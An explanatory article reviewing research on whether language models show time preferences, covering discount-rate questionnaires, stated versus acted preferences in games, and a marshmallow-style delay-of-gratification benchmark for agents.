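These interventions provide better evidence than the questionnaires that something inside the model affects its choices about time, but that something may not be a goal. Adding the pattern also shifted the model's open-ended writing from urgent problems to long-term strategy. The pattern may instead control the time horizon of the model's answers, which a model would need to adjust to advise both a paramedic and a pension fund. Changing that horizon could change the model's advice without changing its goals.

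### What can a choice about money show?

A language model that chooses $1,500 in a year over $1,000 now gives up nothing, because it usually has no bank account and the conversation ends long before any payment is due. Its answer could still reflect a general concern for the future, but there are at least two other explanations.

When a model chooses between money now and money later, it may be giving financial advice. If a user can borrow and lend at 5% a year, $1,040 in a year is worth less than $1,000 now, and $1,060 is worth more, however patient the user is. The choices of a model that gives good advice will therefore reveal its estimate of the interest rate. Researchers could test for this by stating different interest rates in the prompt and checking whether the model's indifference points move with them.

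The model may also be imitating people. Mazyaki and colleagues asked several models to explain their answers. A DeepSeek model that had switched to waiting at the seventh question explained that it had no use for money and had simulated a likely human response. When it got the list again, it switched at the fifth question and said a person could plausibly give either answer. Gemini first described its choice as a personal valuation, then said it had no preferences and had made up an example.

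A model's account of its own reasoning isn't reliable, but DeepSeek's answers are consistent with the account it gave. Assuming hyperbolic discounting, switching at the fifth question implies a discount rate k between 0.009 and 0.013 per day, and switching at the seventh implies one between 0.018 and 0.024. In the other study, k for people was 0.013.

Models are especially likely to imitate human answers when the question is famous. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tests models for hyperbolic discounting with the choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, which comes from the review by Frederick and colleagues. A model trained on descriptions of this experiment might reproduce the usual human answers, or give consistent answers because its training data explains the inconsistency. Neither result would show how the model weighs the future when it has something at stake.

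### Do models act on the preferences they state?

Some evidence suggests that models' stated choices carry over to their other answers. *Utility Engineering* asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest in earlier choices more than 60% of the time. These answers are still only statements, so they don't show whether the models would act on their choices.

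*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between models' stated preferences and their behaviour. Incoherent answers don't explain the gap, because rankings fitted to the stated choices of seven models correctly predicted 94% of further choices on average. These choices were about religions, animals, countries and policies, not time.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found a similar gap between how Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B answered questions and how they played games. When the models divided money in one-off questions, they cared about as much for a partner's payoff as for their own. In games with a partner, they gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff, and their concern for the environment also shrank. How patient a model looks might likewise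 depend on whether it is tested with a questionnaire or a game.

The study's model of behaviour can be used to investigate this because it includes a discount factor and a chance that the player looks only at the immediate gain. In one game, two players draw on a shared stock that can collapse. A player that takes too much might not care about its partner, might discount later rounds, or might not have planned ahead. The last round has no future to discount or plan for, so the player's choice there helps to show how it values the payoffs. Its choices in earlier rounds are then evidence of how it treats the future.

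Separating discounting from poor planning is harder, since both make a player favour immediate gains. The games also lasted at most five rounds, and the estimates started from the assumption that high discount factors are more likely. Abels and colleagues mention another approach, in which researchers estimated discounting from how models searched for jobs. A model that turns down a mediocre offer to wait for a better one is acting patiently, regardless of how it answers questions about money.

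### Waiting for a second marshmallow

Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, measured agents' patience by adapting the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for a larger reward. In each simulated minute, an agent either waited or ate its marshmallow. Eating earned 1 point and ended the agent's run, while waiting the full 20 minutes earned 2 points.

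In 19,200 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 12.5% of the agents ate at the start and another 11.6% ate later. The remaining 76% waited until the end.

Steep discounting could explain the agents that ate immediately. With a discount factor below about 0.966 per minute, 2 points in 20 minutes are worth less than 1 point now. But discounting doesn't easily explain the agents that ate later. The larger reward gets closer every minute while the smaller one stays the same, so an agent that chose to wait at the start should have even more reason to wait after ten minutes, whether its discounting is exponential or hyperbolic. Some of the later eating may have been random, and some a response to other agents. The odds of eating in a given minute were 22% lower when agents couldn't see what the others did.

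The roles in the prompts had much larger effects. The odds of eating were 66 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult. For an agent that was neutral about sweets, they were only 3% as high as for one that craved them. Requiring agents to question themselves before each decision raised the odds by 42%. When Manakina and colleagues removed both the ages and the cravings, almost every agent waited to the end. Much of the impatience in this experiment therefore came from the characters the model was playing.

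The agents without a role may have waited because they cared equally about all 20 minutes, or just because 2 points is a higher score than 1. To test for a pure time preference, researchers would need to offer an agent something it could use, such as extra computing time for a task it was already working on. They could offer a little now or more later, with a credible guarantee that the run would continue. If the agent still chose the smaller amount when it could forecast the result and gained nothing by starting early, that choice would be better evidence of a pure time preference than any of its answers about money.
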